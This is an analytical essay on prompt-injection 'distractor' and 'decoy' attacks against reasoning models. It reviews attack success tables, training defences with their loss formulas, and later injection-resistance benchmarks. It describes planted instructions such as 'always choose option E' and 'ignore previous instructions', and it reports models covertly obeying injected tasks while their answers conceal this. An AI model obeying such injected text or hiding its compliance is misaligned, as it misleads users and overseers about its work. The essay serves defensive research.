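In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained four models to resist planted problems much like OverThink's. They first measured how badly such problems, which they call distractors, affected six models. The distractors were AIME competition mathematics, programming problems, logic puzzles, bracket sequences to complete and simple arithmetic.

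The researchers tested the models with these distractors on five benchmarks: MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), MATH-500 (mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), BFCL (using tools) and JudgeLM (deciding which of two answers is better). The real task was in the developer's instructions and the distractor was in the user's message, whereas OverThink puts the decoy in a retrieved document.

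The attacker's goal also differs from OverThink's. Each distractor came with an instruction that conflicted with the real task, such as to always choose option E. An attack succeeded only if the model got the question right without the distractor and wrong with it. A successful OverThink decoy would count as a failed attack by this measure, because the answer would still be correct.

The table shows the results for two models on MMLU-Redux. Token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

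| Inserted text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 887 | 89.2% | 941 |
| Arithmetic | 89.9% | 903 | below 1% | 1,649 |
| AIME problem | 88.2% | 845 | below 1% | 4,928 |
| Programming problem | 87.2% | 955 | below 1% | 4,739 |
| Logic puzzle | 84.9% | 1,095 | below 1% | 3,373 |
| Bracket sequence | 87.6% | 816 | below 1% | 1,381 |
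| Ordinary injection, no puzzle | 88.9% | 708 | below 1% | 542 |

MMLU questions have only four options, so a model that chooses E is always wrong. DeepSeek-R1 evidently obeyed almost every time.

The last row is an average for four ordinary injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. They did as much damage as the puzzles, so the conflicting instruction probably caused most of the errors on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the presence of reasoning is the main destabilising factor. That explanation fits the tool-use results better, because DeepSeek-R1 fell from 49.8% to 46.2% with ordinary injections but to 9.2% with programming problems.

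Arithmetic distractors and the harder AIME distractors both reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to almost nothing, but the AIME distractors took three times as many tokens.

Claude was the most robust of the six models, though not on every benchmark. On MATH-500, logic puzzles cut its accuracy from 98.0% to 69.2%. A second language model labeled 86.9% of its answers in that test as distracted, counting any answer in which Claude spent tokens on the puzzle. If those labels are right, at least 56% of the answers were both distracted and correct. That is closer to OverThink's outcome, although a user could have seen the puzzle in the answer. The second model may have labeled too many answers as distracted, because Claude's average token count rose only from 1,504 to 1,769.

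Accuracy fell by an average of 60.4% when the distractor came at the end of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 88 percentage points on MMLU-Redux, although the paper's abstract gives 60% as the largest fall. Since distractors did the least harm at the start, placing the user's question after the retrieved text might help a little against injections that compete with the question. A decoy doesn't compete with it, so it may be just as effective in either position.

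### Covert compliance

A model can follow a planted instruction without mentioning it in the answer. Zhang and colleagues sorted distracted responses into three groups:

- In implicit compliance, the model starts on the distractor without noticing that it conflicts with the real task, and the answer reflects this.
- In overt compliance, the model openly says in its answer that it followed the instruction.
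- In covert compliance, the reasoning trace shows the model carrying out the distractor task, but the answer reads as if it came only from the original prompt.

Claude 4 Sonnet did the sorting, using the prompts, the trace and the final answer.

| Model | Implicit | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 39% | 42% |
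| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 57% | 13% | 30% |

These percentages are shares of distracted responses only. On a benchmark such as MMLU-Redux, Claude's 30% therefore applies to a much smaller group than DeepSeek-R1's 75%. Every figure is a whole number, which suggests about 100 responses per model. With samples of that size, the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude is clear, but the difference between Claude and Qwen3-4B could be due to chance.

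Implicit and covert compliance are also hard to distinguish. The paper's definition of covert compliance requires only that the work appear in the trace and not in the answer, but the classifier's instructions add that the model must be aware of what it is doing. An answer may also omit the work for reasons other than concealment, such as when the model has to reply with a single letter and has no room to mention a puzzle.

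With an OverThink decoy, the obfuscation instruction asks for this silence directly.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem, and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Zhang and colleagues compared OLMo-2-7B, an open model, before and after this training. They report that the training improved accuracy on clean prompts but made the model more vulnerable to distractors.

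The column headings in their table show the opposite. Since both the caption and the text contradict the headings, the two labels are very probably swapped. With the labels corrected, the later version did slightly better on clean prompts and worse in all ten attacked tests:

| Benchmark and distractor | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 30.3% | 32.5% |
| MATH, logic | 13.8% | 9.6% |
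| MMLU, none | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| MMLU, arithmetic | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| MMLU, brackets | 17.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers suggest that the training teaches persistence, which carries over to irrelevant problems. That is plausible, but they report no token counts for these two models, so we can't tell whether the later version worked longer on the distractors. The comparison also covers only one pair of fairly small models, and both did very badly on MMLU when attacked.

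### How the training defence works

The defence has two training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In preference training, it sees pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Zhang and colleagues built the data and trained the models as follows:

1. They took ordinary prompts from a public training set and inserted distractors of random types at random positions.
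2. Three reasoning models answered each altered prompt several times.
3. A judging model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked correct, undistracted responses as "chosen" and bad ones as "rejected". The researchers dropped prompts that every model handled well.
4. Human and AI annotators checked the preference pairs, and an AI annotator rated the fine-tuning examples on how much of each response contributed to the answer. This left about 5,100 examples for fine-tuning and 1,500 preference pairs.
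5. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on the chosen examples, then applied preference training to the result.

If x is the attacked prompt and y₊ the chosen response, fine-tuning minimises:

−E[log π(y₊ | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, so the loss falls as the good response becomes more likely. Preference training also uses the rejected response y₋, and compares the model with π₀, a copy of it from before this stage:

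−E[log σ(β(log π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x)))]

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training separates the two responses. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. Preference training alone reduced accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and its largest gain was 1.3 points.

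### Gains in accuracy

After training, the researchers tested the models with AIME, programming and logic distractors in the middle of the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy across the three distractor types, before and after both stages of training.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | IFEval | BFCL | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 57.8% | 28.3 → 76.0% | 37.1 → 46.8% | 31.5 → 51.1% | 5.8 → 57.3% |
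| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 → 60.6% | 42.8 → 89.1% | 28.3 → 33.3% | 31.1 → 46.4% | 3.1 → 32.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2 → 55.1% | 37.5 → 79.3% | 14.4 → 18.7% | 20.4 → 23.8% | 2.4 → 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2 → 39.0% | 77.9 → 81.7% | 16.7 → 18.9% | 19.9 → 22.6% | 5.2 → 3.2% |

Qwen3-8B was the only model to gain more than 50 points on average, and it did so only on MMLU-Redux and JudgeLM. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained little on any benchmark. The paper's summary table lists it at 56.6% on IFEval, but the detailed results average 18.9%.

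The gains also varied by distractor. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-8B improved by about 59 points with AIME problems and 58 with logic puzzles, but only 37 with programming problems. On JudgeLM, it gained 51 to 60 points with each. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, on MATH-500 with logic puzzles, where its accuracy rose from 13% to 88%. These comparisons are approximate, because the untrained models' results for each distractor seem to come from a slightly different set of injections.

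Zhang and colleagues tested only types of distractor that were in the training data. The individual problems may have overlapped too, since the 2025 AIME has only 30 problems and the paper doesn't mention setting any aside for testing. Most of the injections also open with the same phrase, "Before evaluating the answers", so a model could have learned to recognise the template rather than irrelevant tasks in general.

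### What the training cost on ordinary prompts

Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed, except on tool use, where all four models dropped by 1.0 to 4.0 points. The number of tokens changed much more, and the table shows the average for clean prompts before and after training.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | IFEval | BFCL | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,790 → 1,784 | 4,480 → 3,346 | 1,860 → 4,133 | 402 → 498 | 643 → 840 |
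| Qwen3-4B | 1,095 → 1,793 | 4,356 → 3,560 | 2,781 → 4,081 | 391 → 533 | 705 → 708 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2,183 → 10,819 | 3,988 → 13,071 | 5,009 → 14,832 | 1,434 → 2,586 | 2,798 → 6,066 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 1,585 → 2,772 | 4,064 → 4,300 | 2,110 → 8,273 | 347 → 1,878 | 417 → 3,889 |

For an operator trying to limit costs, training Phi-4-mini-reasoning was counterproductive. After training, the model used about 10,800 tokens on a clean MMLU-Redux question, more than the 9,160 it had used before training on a question with an AIME distractor.

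Qwen3-8B did better on the same benchmark. Training left its token use on clean requests unchanged and reduced the tokens added by AIME distractors from about 3,100 to about 2,300. But on IFEval, training added about 2,300 tokens to each clean request and saved about 1,100 on each request with an AIME distractor. It would therefore reduce total token use only if more than about two-thirds of requests were attacked.

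The longer responses may come from the training examples, which larger reasoning models wrote. Anyone who repeats this method should measure how many tokens the trained model uses on text without injected tasks before deploying it.

### Would this training stop a decoy that leaves the answer correct?

Training would probably help less against decoy tasks than the accuracy gains suggest. A language model judged separately whether each trace and each answer was distracted. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning on IFEval with logic puzzles, training cut the share of distracted answers from 47.0% to 20.1%. But the share of distracted traces rose slightly, from 82.0% to 87.4%, and the average response grew from about 13,500 tokens to 18,100. The model ignored the planted instruction more often in its answers but still worked on the puzzle in its traces, which is what Kumar and colleagues want a decoy to achieve.

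Other results were more encouraging. With AIME problems as decoys on MMLU-Redux, training cut the share of distracted Qwen3-8B traces from 90.0% to 16.9%. Some models can evidently learn to skip a decoy puzzle altogether, at least when it is of a familiar type and comes with an obviously wrong instruction.

The weakness comes partly from the training data. According to the paper's appendix, a response could be used as a rejected example only if it was completely wrong. Preference training therefore never discouraged models from solving the planted puzzle and then answering correctly. The fine-tuning examples may have discouraged this a little, because the selection favoured responses whose sentences contributed to the answer.

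OverThink decoys also lack the conflict that these models could learn to notice in an instruction to choose option E, which contradicts the developer's instructions. A context-agnostic decoy only asks for extra work first, and a context-aware decoy claims that the work is necessary.

A developer could fix the data by pairing two correct responses to the same attacked document, one that ignores the decoy and one that solves it. Preference training would then push the model towards the shorter trace. In reinforcement learning, the reward could include the extra tokens:

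reward = correctness − λ · max(0, T′ − T) / T

T is the average number of reasoning tokens on the clean document, T′ is the number on the altered one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a decoy raised reasoning from 500 tokens to 5,500, the last fraction would be 10, so even a λ of 0.05 would subtract half a point from the reward. A reward for correctness alone would give the same response full marks. Comparing each document with its own clean version should avoid penalising long reasoning on difficult documents.

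*TRACER* (2026) comes closest to this idea. This reinforcement learning method requires the model's reasoning under attack to stay consistent with its reasoning on the clean input. A model that solved a decoy Markov decision process while answering a question about museum hours would clearly break that rule. However, the method applies the rule when the injected evidence is invalid, and a puzzle isn't evidence, so a developer might have to extend the method to cover decoys.

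### Training against an automated attacker

Large developers now automatically generate injections for training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI uses to attack its other models. During GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's injections with the ordinary training tasks, and GPT-5.6 became more resistant as training went on. OpenAI had been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

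That history allows a rough check on whether training against injections also protects against decoys. GPT-5.4 came after GPT-5.2, so it presumably had some of this training, but decoys still made it use about four times as many reasoning tokens in the coding tests by Kumar and colleagues. The attacks OpenAI trains on probably include few harmless puzzles, and GPT-5.4 might have used even more tokens without the training.

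Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A developer training a model against decoys should therefore vary the puzzles, the pretexts and the documents, because ten thousand Markov decision processes with different rewards might teach the model only to recognise Markov decision processes.

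### How well current models resist injection

As of late 2026, the leading models resist ordinary injections much better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections its model resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 18 times fewer attacks succeeded. The tests used GPT-Red, and the training used the same approach, so the test attacks probably resembled those used in training.

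Tests by the security company Gray Swan are a better guide because the attacks come from outside OpenAI. They use 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions and measure the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Claude's results on a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts.

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
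|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The improvement within each company is clearer than the difference between companies, because the two may not have used the same attacks or safeguards.

The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agents in 129 scenarios. With a sample of that size, attacks could still succeed up to about 2% of the time. Resistance to indirect injection seems to have improved again in Anthropic's later models, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card.

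Determined attackers still sometimes succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% that depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. Participants could see the whole conversation, which someone who edits a web page normally couldn't. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

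The security company PromptArmor runs a newer benchmark based on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. According to PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, this benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why a solved decoy would probably pass these tests

None of these results shows how often a model solves a decoy task. In the public competition, a successful attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. A decoy would easily stay hidden, but it would not cause a harmful action. Gray Swan's attacks target outcomes such as data theft, destroyed data and unauthorised payments, and PromptArmor looks for stolen data, ransomware and tampering with systems. A model that used 10,000 tokens on a Sudoku and then did its job correctly would count as having resisted the attack.

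In its internal tests, OpenAI defines indirect injection more broadly, as malicious instructions in outside content that are meant to make an agent go beyond the user's request. An instruction to solve an unrelated puzzle arguably fits this definition, but a grader that looks only at the agent's actions and final answer would have no reason to mark solving it as a failure.

Testers could fill this gap with little extra work, because they already run each model on documents with injections. They would need to add decoys to the set of attacks, run the same tasks on clean documents, and publish the token counts alongside the success rates. Until they do, an operator choosing between two models should run a small decoy test on both, even if one scores much better at resisting injections.
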